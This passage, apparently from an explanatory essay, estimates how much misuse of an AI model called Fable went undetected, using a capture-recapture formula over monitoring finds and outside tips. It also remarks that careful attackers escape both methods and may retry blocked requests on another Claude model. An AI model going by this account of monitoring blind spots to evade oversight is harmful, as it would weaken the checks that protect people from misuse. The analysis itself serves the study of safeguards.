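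total cases ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

If monitoring found 20 cases and outside tips found ten, with five found by both, the estimated total would be 40. The developer would know of 25 and have missed about 15. Careful attackers tend to escape both methods, so the true number would probably be higher.

The short period and the easier alternatives are enough to explain the result on their own, though the guard probably contributed. Anthropic could separate these explanations better by publishing how many accounts tried to misuse Fable, how many of them the classifiers stopped, and how many then tried the same thing on another Claude model.
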